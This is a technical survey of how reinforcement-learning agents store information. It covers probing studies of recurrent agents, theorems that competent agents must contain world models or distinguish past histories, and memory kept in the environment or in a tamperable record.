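| Task | Reward-trained bottleneck | Prediction-trained bottleneck | Recurrent units behind the prediction-trained bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| two levers with fixed odds | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.214 |
| tiger, 80 per cent accurate listening | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.283 |
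| moving tiger, 70 per cent accurate listening | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.207 |
| oracle bandit | 0.513 | 0.023 | 0.393 |
| cart with a hidden goal | 0.305 | 0.132 | 0.328 |

Both agents scored close to the optimum in most of the tasks, so near-optimal behaviour there did not require a compact belief. In two harder tasks, only the prediction-trained agent scored close to the optimum. One was the version of the tiger problem in which listening is 70 per cent accurate and the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step. The other was the oracle bandit, which has eleven levers and lasts six steps. One of the first ten levers pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but the amount reveals which lever pays 5. The reward-trained agent learned to pull the eleventh lever first but did not use this information consistently.

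Prediction-trained memory also transferred better. The researchers trained the agents on the moving tiger with 70 per cent accurate listening, then tested them at 80 per cent accuracy without further training. The prediction-trained agent averaged −15.9 and the reward-trained one −25.6. Training the memory on reward as well as prediction did not make it match the belief more closely, so prediction seems to account for most of the benefit.

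Even in the prediction-trained agent, the recurrent units carry the memory forward, and the agent computes the bottleneck afresh from them at each step. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026) describes LSTMs and GRUs as implicit belief estimators, a common view in the field. The results of Kuo and colleagues support this view insofar as a belief can be computed from the hidden state, but the hidden state also contains much more than that belief. A designer who wants the two to match more closely can build the belief into the network. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) does this by giving the policy an explicit estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, both computed from running totals of fixed size.

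### Foraging from memory

Researchers cannot calculate the correct belief in larger environments, so they look for particular kinds of information in the hidden state instead. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) describes agents in ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 squares. An agent sees only a small part of the grid and has to find food and water while avoiding predators. Food grows in scattered patches that run out and slowly refill, and an agent that dies starts again in a new arena.

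The agent was a standard GRU network trained by a model-free method, which learns from reward without building an explicit model of the environment. Agents without memory could not survive for long. The recurrent agents first looped out from their starting point and back, each time in a new direction, and later travelled mostly between patches they had already found. They preferred patches they had visited recently or that had yielded more food, even after hundreds of steps or more.

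A decoder reading the hidden state could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead with high accuracy. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) cites this and the agents' behaviour as evidence that planning and memory do not require an explicit world model. The evidence for memory is strong because the agents returned to places they could no longer see. The evidence for planning is weaker. If an agent always heads for the most recently visited patch, its hidden state will predict where it is going even if it never compares routes. The researchers had also trained the network to report its own position, which probably made positions easier to decode, and they did not alter the hidden state to see whether the agent would change course.

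Memory does not always make foraging efficient. In a different foraging task, *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) found that model-free agents wandered, while agents that learned a recurrent model of the environment foraged almost optimally.

### Does the agent use what a decoder finds?

A decoder may find information that the agent never uses. The belief is a function of the history, so any hidden state that is different for each history determines the belief, and a powerful enough decoder can recover it by doing the Bayesian updating itself.

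Mikulik and colleagues encountered this problem with untrained networks. A large network with random weights tends to send each history to a different hidden state, so it records the past without having learned anything. In one of their bandit tasks, the error in decoding the optimal agent's state was 0.028 before training and 0.040 after it, even though the network played far better after training.

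Linear decoders are less open to this objection because they can do little computation of their own, but they can still find information that has no effect on behaviour. To find out whether the agent uses that information, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see what the agent does.

The two-way simulation test includes a limited change of this kind, since the network has to choose its output from a state calculated from the belief alone. In the tiger problem with 80 per cent accurate listening, the states Kuo and colleagues calculated for the reward-trained agent's recurrent units matched the real ones poorly, with an error of about 0.25. Yet the agent's return from these states was within about 0.04 of the optimal agent's. Most of the extra information in the recurrent units therefore seems to have little effect on the choice of action. But the test replaces the whole state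 at once, so it does not identify which part represents the belief or show what would happen if that part were wrong.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made more precise changes. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Its recurrent network has a block of numbers for each square of the board. The researchers trained linear decoders to predict from each block whether the agent would later step onto that square or push a box off it, and the direction of either move. The decoders' predictions were much better than those of similar decoders given only the board, and together they usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

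The researchers then edited the routes in levels they had built with a short solution and a longer one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the pattern that the decoder associated with "never" to the blocks along the short route, and the pattern for the required direction to the start of the long route. The agent then took the longer route in 90 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random patterns of similar size. When they edited a box's route, the agent pushed the box the longer way in 56 to 81 per cent of trials, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random patterns.

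This is good evidence that the agent acts on the decoded information. But the information is a plan rather than a belief about hidden facts, since a Sokoban player sees the whole board. A memoryless policy could be optimal, as in any MDP, although its circuit might be very large. The hidden state saves computation by carrying a partly finished plan to the next step. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a feedforward network, which keeps nothing between steps.

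### Memory and thinking time

The Sokoban agent carries its hidden state from one step to the next and runs its update rule three times within each step before acting. When it had to stand still for its first five steps, it made 15 extra updates but got no new information about the puzzle, because the board stayed the same. The decoded plans improved with each update, and the agent solved more levels.

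Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On Computation and Reinforcement Learning*, studied repeated computation separately from memory. Their network applies one recurrent block N times to the current input, chooses an action, and resets the block's registers to zero before the next input. The policy is therefore memoryless however large N is.

They proved that more computation can still be essential. Let t(n) and g(n) be two time limits for choosing an action when the state is n bits long, with g(n) growing more slowly than t(n)/log t(n). Then there is an MDP in which some optimal policy runs in time at most proportional to t(n), while every policy limited to g(n) scores worse by an arbitrarily large amount. The theorem limits the length of the policy's program, so a policy cannot make up for lack of time by storing more and more answers. The proof adapts the time hierarchy theorem,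 a classical result that computers can solve more problems given more time.

In experiments on 31 tasks, performance generally improved with more repetitions, by up to eight times between one repetition and ten. One task was a version of the puzzle Lights Out, where pressing a switch also flips its neighbours. The agents trained on targets that took few moves and were then tested on targets that took more. On a four-by-five board, the network with five repetitions succeeded 72 per cent of the time. Two feedforward networks, one with a comparable number of weights and the other with several times as many, succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

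The benefit of extra repetitions came mainly from what the network could compute, rather than from exploring better and collecting more useful experience. Ghugare and colleagues tested this by training a network with five repetitions on data collected by an agent with only one, and it still gained most of the improvement. In a box-moving task, the extra repetitions helped most in the first half of an episode, when the right choice was hardest to find and mistakes mattered most.

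Ghugare and colleagues suggest that limited computation may act like partial observability, which could explain why researchers have used recurrent policies even for tasks where the agent sees everything. A state that an agent has no time to analyse is, in effect, partly hidden from it. With more computation, a Sokoban agent that lost its hidden state could work out a plan again from the board, but a ForageWorld agent in the same position could not recover the location of a food patch it no longer sees, however long it computed.

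## Proofs that competent agents must store information (2024 to 2026)

Experiments on trained networks show what those networks store, but they cannot rule out an agent with a different design that performs equally well and stores less. Ruling that out requires a proof that assumes only that the agent performs well, and the best-known attempt at such a proof is more than fifty years old.

### The good regulator theorem

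Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a system that is in state s with some fixed probability, and a regulator that responds with an action r. The state and action together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Their theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator picks its action by a fixed function of the state, r = h(s). They called such a regulator a model of the system and concluded that a brain must build models of its environment.

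To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. Moving probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one makes the distribution more uneven and so lowers its entropy. An even split between two outcomes has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 60–40 split has 0.97. All the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so the designer can keep one of them and drop the rest.

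The function h is a deterministic memoryless policy, so the theorem shows that a regulator gains nothing by randomising, which is much weaker than the claim in the paper's title. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that h may be constant. If one valve setting keeps a tank at the same level in any weather, a regulator that never touches the valve is optimal, and it counts as a model of the weather. The entropy criterion is also odd, since a heating system that held a house at freezing point all year would score perfectly. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, but dismissed those as unnecessarily complex.

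The mathematician John Baez, cited in a comment under John Wentworth's 2021 post *fixing the good regulator theorem*, also questioned whether the 1970 paper proves what it set out to prove. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Under their replacement theorem, whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them on what it senses. Like Biehl and Virgo's earlier work on interpreting machines as having beliefs, the theorem does not establish what the agent physically stores.

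### Reading transition probabilities off a policy

Richens and colleagues wanted a result about the true dynamics of the environment. Their environment is an MDP with finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as an extra input instead of a reward. A simple goal is to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, or a choice between two or more such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

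The agent's policy π is deterministic and has to satisfy a regret condition. For every goal ψ of depth at most n,

P(π achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability with which any policy achieves ψ)

With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 90 per cent as often as the best policy for that goal.

Suppose a researcher knows an agent's policy and wants to find P, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The researcher sets a goal that requires the agent to start with one of two specified actions, then take action a in state s a total of N times. If the agent starts with one, it succeeds when s′ follows at most r times, and if it starts with the other, it succeeds when s′ follows more than r times. The agent cannot influence the count after its first action, so an optimal agent's choice of first action reveals which result is more likely.

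The researcher then repeats the question for each r from 0 to N. If P is 0.3 and N is 10, the chance of at most two occurrences is 38 per cent and the chance of at most three is 65 per cent. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than r" up to r = 2 and on "at most r" from r = 3 onwards. A switch at that point is possible only if P lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. More attempts narrow the range. An agent that is not quite optimal may switch a little early or late, which widens it again. Richens and colleagues proved that the error of the estimate is at most

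√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3 and goals of depth 1,001, this is about 0.02 for an optimal agent and 0.03 for one that succeeds half as often. Applying the method to every s, a and s′ gives the whole transition function, which is a world model in the usual sense.

The length of the goals matters, because Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that is optimal only for goals about the very next step need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. The regret condition is demanding because it has to hold for every goal on the list. In their experiment on random environments with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals of every depth tested. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the mean error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

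Richens and colleagues concluded that there is no "model-free" way to build a general agent. The theorem supports this in the sense that anyone who has the agent's policy can work out the environment's dynamics. They add that it does not show that the agent uses a world model to plan, or that it knows anything about its environment in a deeper sense. An earlier theorem, which Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024, concerns changes in the environment instead of the goal. It shows that an agent that keeps its regret low across a wide enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model. In both theorems, the agent is told which goal or change it faces.

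### Random policies and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, dropped two of the assumptions. If the policy may randomise, the method still works, but only for δ below one half. The limit comes from the bets. An agent that opens every bet with a coin toss wins half the time, and the best policy wins at most all of the time, so the coin-tosser satisfies the condition with δ = ½ and reveals nothing. Below that limit, with N attempts and L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error is at most

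√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N

For P = 0.3, δ = 0.2 and 500 attempts, this comes to about 0.03.

Cifuentes also found simpler bets that are enough for a deterministic agent. The agent chooses between betting that it will get s′ on each of j attempts and betting that it will miss s′ on each of k attempts, so its choice shows whether Pʲ is larger than (1 − P)ᵏ. With P = 0.3, an optimal agent prefers betting on one hit to betting on four misses in a row (0.30 against 0.24), but prefers betting on three misses in a row to betting on one hit (0.34 against 0.30). Those two choices place P between 0.28 and 0.32. The error shrinks as (log N)/N, which is faster than before, and the agent has to be competent at far fewer goals.

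The theorem extends to partial observation, and holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that its percepts carry no information. This is possible because the goals still refer to the hidden states. After its first action, an agent can do no better than move at random, which eventually takes it to s and makes it try a there as often as the goal requires. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out. Its competence therefore depends entirely on its first action, and to choose that action well it must have P built in. Cifuentes points out that the result could fail if delay carried a penalty, and that it does fail for goals stated in terms of percepts, since an agent that sees nothing can be optimal for those without knowing the dynamics.

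### A world model in fixed wiring

An agent built only to win the bets of Richens and colleagues can keep this information in a table that never changes while the agent runs. The table lists the opening action for each goal, and the transition probabilities can be recovered from it. After the opening action, the agent follows a fixed rule for each state that leads it back to s, where it takes action a. It does not have to count its attempts, because the count does not affect what it should do. The only internal state it needs is one bit, which records that it has taken the opening action.

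An agent that can pursue every goal up to depth n needs more memory than this, because it has to record its progress through a sequence of sub-goals. The dynamics of the environment can still be built into the wiring, just as the results of backward induction are built into a circuit's gates.

A theorem on ordinary reward makes the point more sharply. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, asked how much an observer learns about an unknown environment by being shown an optimal policy for it. The environment has n states and m actions, the agent sees the state, and the reward depends on the state and is not the same everywhere. The observer starts with a uniform distribution over all possible transition probabilities. The answer is exactly

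n log₂ m bits

whether the agent maximises discounted, average or finite-horizon reward (with a minor exception for runs of a single step).

The proof divides the space of environments according to which of the mⁿ deterministic memoryless policies is best. Two policies can tie for best only if the transition probabilities satisfy an exact equation, and the environments that satisfy it have zero volume, so almost every environment has one best policy. Each policy is best in an equal share of the space, because swapping the effects of two policies' actions in every state where they differ turns an environment where the first is best into one where the second is best, and the swap preserves volume. Learning which policy is optimal therefore cuts the space to 1/mⁿ of its size, which amounts to log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

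For 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits. The environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so an agent with a single goal needs to reflect only a small part of them. Writing down the policy takes exactly the same number of bits, so an optimal policy in this setting contains only information about its environment. Because the policy is memoryless, a circuit without registers can hold all of it.

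Wiring can do this only if the designer knew the environment, or a training process fitted the wiring to it, before the run began. The wiring cannot encode which environment the agent is in if the agent must find that out during the run.

### Pasts that an agent cannot afford to merge

The sufficiency of belief states sets an upper limit on what an agent has to remember, and two papers of 2026 supply lower limits. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, again works with bets. A test consists of a fixed series of actions and a set of possible percept sequences, and the agent bets on whether the percepts that follow will fall in that set. Suppose two histories end with the same percept, but after one of them the right bet is "yes", with probability at least ½ + d, and after the other it is "no", with at least the same probability. An agent that is in the same memory state after both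 must bet in the same way after both. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance of winning and averaged over the two histories, is then at least

2d / (1 + 2d)

With d = 0.3, the best agent wins 80 per cent of these bets. The merging agent wins 50 per cent on average whatever it does, so its regret is 0.375. If only a fraction q of the bets in an evaluation involve these merged histories, the bound is q times as large. Nayebi's theorem requires only a limit on average regret, and it covers random policies.

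Nayebi's argument works much like the Myhill–Nerode theorem, but it also quantifies how much an agent loses by merging two pasts that need separate states. Nayebi stresses that an agent still loses nothing by dropping distinctions that no bet tests.

Simple bets only force an agent to distinguish whether a probability is above or below one half. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An optimal agent switches to the lottery when the lottery's chance of winning exceeds the test's probability. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of the recovered probability is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²), so ten lotteries and an optimal agent give a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05.

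An agent's memory has to distinguish pasts that call for different bets, but this result does not show that it has to store beliefs as numbers. Fixed gates can turn each memory state into the right number. In the corridor task with a sign that is right 80 per cent of the time, an agent facing these lotteries has to act on the figure 0.8, but it needs only one bit of memory, for the sign. The figure is the same on every run, so it can be built into the wiring.

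Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, proved a similar limit for agents that act in the world instead of placing bets. At the start of a run, the environment is in one of several hidden "domains", each with its own dynamics. The agent sees the state and its goal at every step, but not the domain. Its memory M is some function of the history, and its action depends only on M and the goal. Two domains A and B must be kept apart if there are a goal and a visible state s† such that

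- every policy close enough to optimal in A is at s† at time u with probability at least ρ, and every such policy in B is there at time v with at least the same probability;
- the good actions at s† in A and the good actions there in B have no member in common, and in each domain every good action is worth at least g more than any other action.

Let a single policy score within ε of the best possible in every domain and for every goal, where "best possible" means the score of an agent that knows the domain. With a discount factor of γ, define

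- η_A = ε / (ρ γᵘ g)
- η_B = ε / (ρ γᵛ g)

The theorem compares the agent's memory on reaching s† in A with its memory on reaching s† in B. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Here it is at least

1 − η_A − η_B

if that is positive, and it always is when ε is small enough.

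The proof has three steps:

1. Let x be the probability that the agent, having reached s† in A, takes an action outside the good set. Switching to a good action there and continuing optimally would raise its score by at least ργᵘgx. No policy can gain more than ε, so x is at most η_A. By the same argument, the agent takes a good action in B with probability at least 1 − η_B.
2. For each memory state, let F be the probability that the agent takes an action that is good in A. On average, F is at least 1 − η_A when the domain is A. When the domain is B, the agent nearly always takes actions from the other set, so F averages at most η_B.
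3. If a quantity between 0 and 1 has different averages under two distributions, their total variation distance is at least the difference between the averages. This gives the bound.

The cue-and-corridor task fits the theorem if the run begins at a common starting square, the sign appears one step later and each corridor square has its own percept. The domain is then the side with the reward, and s† is the junction, which the agent reaches at step 12. A correct turn earns one point more than a wrong one. If γ = 0.99 and the agent scores within 0.05 of the best possible score, η is about 0.056 in both domains, so the distance is at least 0.89. A one-bit register that holds the correct side 94.4 per cent of the time would meet this bound exactly.

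Because the visible state is the same in both cases, the difference in M must come from something earlier. It need not be an observation of the domain, since a clock is enough if the agent reaches s† at different times in A and B. The theorem also does not specify where the record is kept. M can be any function of the history, including the whole history, so an agent that receives its full past as input satisfies the theorem without any registers. The agent can also treat domains as the same if they differ only in ways that don't matter to its choices, since the theorem applies only where the good actions do not overlap.

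### From memory to local dynamics

Yamin and colleagues' second theorem concerns how much of the environment's dynamics can be decoded from such a memory. It uses extra "probe" goals that depend on the state one step ahead. For example, a probe might give one point if the next square is the one above the agent and zero otherwise, so an action's value is the probability that it moves the agent up. More generally, a probe's value is the average of a test function, with values between −1 and 1, over the possible next states.

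The theorem assumes that some function of the memory state can predict the value of each action for each probe to within e₁, and that the probes match the intended test functions to within e₂. If two histories leave the agent in the same memory state, the averages of any test function over the next state then differ by at most

2(e₁ + e₂)

even if the histories come from different domains. The reason is that one prediction has to serve for both histories. It is within e₁ of each true value, so the true values are within 2e₁ of each other, and the mismatch between probes and test functions adds at most 2e₂.

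It follows that a decoder can map each memory state to the true transition probabilities after one chosen history that leads to it. For any other history that leads to that state, these probabilities are wrong by at most the same amount. If small errors in the dynamics cause only small errors in planning, an agent could plan with the decoded probabilities.

The second theorem's conclusion follows mostly from its assumption that one-step consequences can already be predicted from the agent's memory. An agent can act well without such a memory, so this theorem, unlike the first, does not derive a fact about memory from good performance. The decoder may also contain most of the knowledge. If there are two domains, the memory has to supply only the current square and one bit for the domain, and the decoder's table can supply everything else.

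### ForkWorld

To test the theorems, Yamin and colleagues built a small grid called ForkWorld. The agent walks along a corridor to a fork, where one three-square arm leads up and another leads down. It sees its position and which end it should reach. The up and down buttons work as labeled in the "normal" domain and are reversed in the "swapped" domain. The agent can't tell from the corridor which domain it is in. Reaching the correct end earns 1 point, reaching the wrong end earns nothing, each move subtracts 0.01, and a run stops after 50 steps.

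They trained six kinds of agent for 5,000 runs each, with eight random seeds per kind. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded. It also shows how accurately a linear classifier could identify the domain from an agent's internal activity when the agent returned to the fork, and how often a decoder mispredicted the next square there, with and without access to that activity.

| Agent | Success | Domain identified on later visits | Decoder error | Error without memory |
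|---|---|---|---|---|
| memoryless | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| last three observations and two actions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| recurrent, sees states | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| recurrent, sees states and its own actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| memoryless, told the domain | 1.00 | – | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| recurrent, told the domain | 0.78 | – | 0.00 | 0.52 |

On the first visit to the fork, the classifier was right 48 per cent of the time for all four agents that were not told the domain, no better than chance. After one step into an arm and back, the agents with memory had learned what the buttons do, and the classifier could read this from their activity almost perfectly. Some of the classifier's errors are therefore unavoidable, because on a first visit there is no way to predict which way a button will move the agent.

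The agent with the three-step window did at least as well as the recurrent ones. It has only a delay line of the kind Kleene analysed, with no loop. That is enough for this task because whenever the agent is in an arm or has just come back from one, its last vertical move is still in the window.

The environment and the tested policies are deterministic, so each trained network either always or never succeeds for a given goal and domain. With eight networks and four combinations of goal and domain, each kind of agent's success rate is based on only 32 distinct outcomes. The window agent succeeded in 28 of them and the two recurrent agents in 24 and 25, a difference too small to be strong evidence that the window agent is better.

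The recurrent agent that was told the domain did not need memory, yet it succeeded in only 25 of 32 cases, the same number as the recurrent agent that had to infer the domain from states and actions. The recurrent agents' shortfall from a perfect score therefore seems to reflect the difficulty of training recurrent networks at least as much as the difficulty of the task. Training also affected the memoryless agent. Yamin and colleagues attribute its score of 0.19 to contradictory feedback at the fork, which left many of the networks lingering there or going back into the corridor until time ran out. Their theorem implies only that a memoryless agent cannot be close to optimal in both domains, and does not predict this particular score.

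### How well a memoryless agent could do

Yamin and colleagues state that no memoryless agent can succeed more than half the time in ForkWorld. This is true of any memoryless agent that commits to an arm at the fork, since whichever button it presses is wrong in one of the two domains. It is also true of the memoryless agents they tested, which always took the action they rated highest. Such an agent may back out of the wrong arm, but when it returns to the fork, it presses the same button and reenters that arm.

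A memoryless agent that randomises can do better, because its position holds a clue to the domain. Take arms of length two and let the goal be the upper end. The agent presses "up" with probability p at the fork, q on the square above it and r on the square below, and otherwise presses "down". Each trip out of the fork ends at the correct end, at the wrong end or back at the fork. If there is no time limit, only the ratio of the first two probabilities matters:

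- normal domain: pq to (1 − p)(1 − r)
- swapped domain: (1 − p)(1 − q) to pr

If r = 0, the agent always presses "down" on the square below the fork. In the swapped domain this takes it back to the fork, so it never reaches the wrong end and eventually succeeds as long as p and q are both below 1. With a fair coin at the fork (p = ½), its chance of success in the normal domain is q/(1 + q). As q approaches 1, this chance approaches one half, and the agent's average success rate over the two domains approaches 75 per cent.

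The agent can do better than 75 per cent, however. Suppose it presses "up" at the fork 99 per cent of the time and tosses a fair coin on the square above. In the normal domain the ratio of success to failure is 0.495 to 0.01, so it succeeds 98 per cent of the time. In the swapped domain it always succeeds in the end, so the average is 99 per cent, and the designer can bring this as close to 100 per cent as desired by moving p closer to 1. An agent that nearly always presses "up" but ends up below the fork is almost certainly in the swapped domain, so "down" is the right button there.

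The method is slow. With p = 0.99, the agent needs about 400 steps on average to succeed in the swapped domain. If it has only 50 steps, including three to reach the fork, p = 0.8 and q = ½ work better, succeeding about 79 per cent of the time with arms of length two.

These policies do not contradict the memory theorem, which requires the wrong action at the fork to be worse than the right one by some amount g. If there is no penalty for delay, the agent can undo a wrong step without loss, so g is zero and the theorem does not apply. In ForkWorld as tested, the move penalty and a discount factor of 0.99 make g about 0.04. The theorem then applies to agents that score within about 0.02 of one that knows the domain. An agent without that knowledge cannot score within this margin, because in one of the domains it has at least an even chance of a wrong step when it first reaches the fork. An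 agent that did score within the margin would also seldom return to the fork, and the classifier found the domain only on return visits. The experiment therefore illustrates the idea behind the theorem without meeting its conditions. A short vertical passage before the fork would let the agent learn what the buttons do before its first choice.

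## Memory kept in the environment or the transcript (2012 to 2026)

The theorems that require an agent to remember something do not specify where it must keep the record. In the cue-and-corridor task, an agent with no registers can succeed every time if the building is changed slightly.

### A lane in place of a register

Suppose the corridor has a left lane and a right lane, and the agent can see which one it is in, including at the junction. The following policy uses only the present percept:

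- at a sign that reads L, step into the left lane, and at one that reads R, step into the right lane
- in the corridor, go straight on
- at the junction, turn left from the left lane and right from the right lane

The agent always turns the correct way, however long the corridor is, so this memoryless policy is optimal. The agent's position now holds the bit that the register held before.

Whether this bit counts as internal state depends on where we draw the boundary of the agent. The robot is a two-state machine if we count its position as part of the robot, but memoryless if we count it as part of the environment.

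If an agent has no registers, the past can affect the future only through the environment. Let W be the complete current state of the environment. The agent's percept depends on W, its action depends on the percept, and the next state depends on W and the action. An observer who knows W therefore learns nothing more about the future from the past. If the agent has registers, the observer also needs to know their contents. In the corridor with lanes, an observer can predict the turn from the robot's position, but in the original corridor the observer would have to inspect the robot's internal state.

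A bit is less secure stored in the agent's lane than in a register, because a knock that moves the agent into the other lane would not change a register. If such a knock occurs with probability 0.01 at each of ten steps, the agent reaches the junction in the correct lane with probability ½(1 + 0.98¹⁰), or about 0.91.

Simulated robots have also evolved to use their environment as memory, without being designed to do so. Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, evolved neural networks to steer robots through a maze with two junctions in a row. Two green markers in the first corridor, each on the left or right, indicated the two turns. The researchers repeatedly mutated the networks and kept those whose robots ended up closest to the target. The best robot without internal state reached the correct one of four destinations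 in 71.7 per cent of trials. The best robots with each of two kinds of internal state did so in 92.8 and 96.3 per cent.

The robot without internal state moved towards each marker as it passed. Its position and heading at the first junction then determined the direction and width of its turn, and the width determined its position in the next corridor. A small network could predict the final destination with 84 per cent accuracy from the robot's position and heading 40 centimetres before the first junction.

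Robots with internal state also stored the cue mainly in their position. Carvalho and Nolfi moved robots to where they would have been if they were heading for a different destination. The best robots without recurrent connections then went to that destination 98 per cent of the time. The best recurrent robot recovered in 60 per cent of trials, but never after being held in place for three seconds.

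Carvalho and Nolfi also tried corridors only 29 centimetres wide, which left a 17-centimetre robot little room to store information in its position. Even when their networks could hold state, most of the evolved robots went to the same destination nearly every time and were right in about a quarter of trials. A good solution in narrow corridors would need internal state, so this result is about what an evolutionary search finds rather than what the task requires.

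*Making the Environment an Informative Place* (Pezzulo and Nolfi, 2019) suggests that actions like these can turn parts of a POMDP into a simpler MDP. The agent acts so that its later percepts will contain the information it needs.

### A record the environment can rewrite

Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012) considers an agent whose entire memory is part of the environment. At each step, the agent's memory is whatever the environment produced at the previous step. Some environments return the true history with the latest action and percept added, but others can return a false history.

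A deterministic agent can detect some forgeries by working out what it would have done after each recorded series of percepts and checking whether the recorded action matches. But an environment can alter the record repeatedly and still pass this check. For example, it can let the history grow by ten steps, delete the last five, change the last remaining percept and continue from there. Every action still in the record is one the agent would have taken.

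A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue it would not always be enough. The environment can wait until a reward-seeking agent has become predictable and then switch back and forth between two invented histories of the right length. They expect an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward to be harder to fool, because the environment cannot keep predicting its actions. They give arguments for these claims but not full proofs.

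They did prove that memory tampering can make randomness necessary. In their example, the environment notes the agent's second action. From the third step on, it pays 1 for any different action and nothing for the same one. As long as the agent earns nothing, the environment keeps resetting its memory to the same contents. A deterministic agent therefore repeats its second action forever and earns 0. With two actions to choose from, an agent that tosses a coin averages ½. (The paper gives the average for a uniformly random agent as 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. The payments it describes imply 1 − 1/|A|, which is the same only for two actions.)

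An agent would do better with one register that the environment cannot modify than with the coin. It could use the register to record that the second step has passed, then switch to another action and earn 1 at every later step. An agent that uses the coin also can't check its record by recomputing its past actions, because it chose them at random. Orseau and Ring leave open how such an agent could verify its history.

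An agent that knows its memory may be false has to work out which environments could have produced its current memory, and after how many steps. The answer depends on its earlier actions, which depended on memories it no longer has. Orseau and Ring address this problem by giving equal weight to every possible sequence of past actions of a given length, though they suspect there may be no uniquely correct way to assign the probabilities.

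### Reliable traces

An environment can also keep a record that the agent can trust. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees that another particular observation occurred earlier. In the paper's example, a reader who folds down the corner of a page can be certain, whenever she sees the folded page, that she once saw it unfolded. In the corridor with lanes, an agent that follows the policy above and sees the junction from the left lane can be equally certain that the sign read L.

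Their main theorem states that a history containing an artifact can lose one observation without becoming less informative about what comes next. Let H be the history, H′ the same history without the earlier observation X that the artifact guarantees, and O the next observation. Writing I for mutual information, the chain rule gives

I(O; H) = I(O; H′) + I(O; X | H′)

The last term is the extra information X provides to someone who already has H′. It is zero because H′ contains the artifact, which determines X. The proof assumes that the artifact also shows how long ago X occurred, which a folded page alone does not.

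The definition does not require an artifact to be useful. In the original corridor, the junction is an artifact because reaching it guarantees that the agent saw the corridor one step earlier, but this does not help the agent choose which way to turn. The definition also excludes useful traces that are slightly unreliable. If the agent can be knocked out of its lane, the lane is no longer an artifact, although it still indicates the sign correctly 91 per cent of the time. Martin and colleagues leave uncertain traces to later work.

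In their experiments, an agent had to find a hidden goal in a 13-by-13 grid. Each square had its own faint pattern of black and white pixels. The agents were simple learners that estimated the value of each of four moves as a weighted sum of the pixels in view. Martin and colleagues varied the number of weights per move and compared an unmarked grid with grids that had various marks. The table shows the average total reward over 30 runs, with one point for each visit to the goal.

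| Weights per move | No marks | Shortest path drawn in | Landmarks | Agent's own fading trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 193 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,368 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,657 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,475 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,509 | 8,085 |

Martin and colleagues say an agent has externalised memory if it needs less capacity to reach the same performance when artifacts are present. An agent with 16 weights per move earned more than three times as much reward with the shortest path marked on the grid as an agent with 64 weights per move did on the unmarked grid.

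"Memory" here means the agent's weights rather than registers. The weights are internal state because they carry experience forward while the agent learns, but the agent chooses each move from the current image alone. The number of weights also determines how much of the image the agent sees, so an agent with 16 weights receives only the middle four-by-four pixels. A drawn path makes the right move much easier to work out from a few pixels. The result therefore has as much to do with the size of the function the agent has to learn as with its need to remember.

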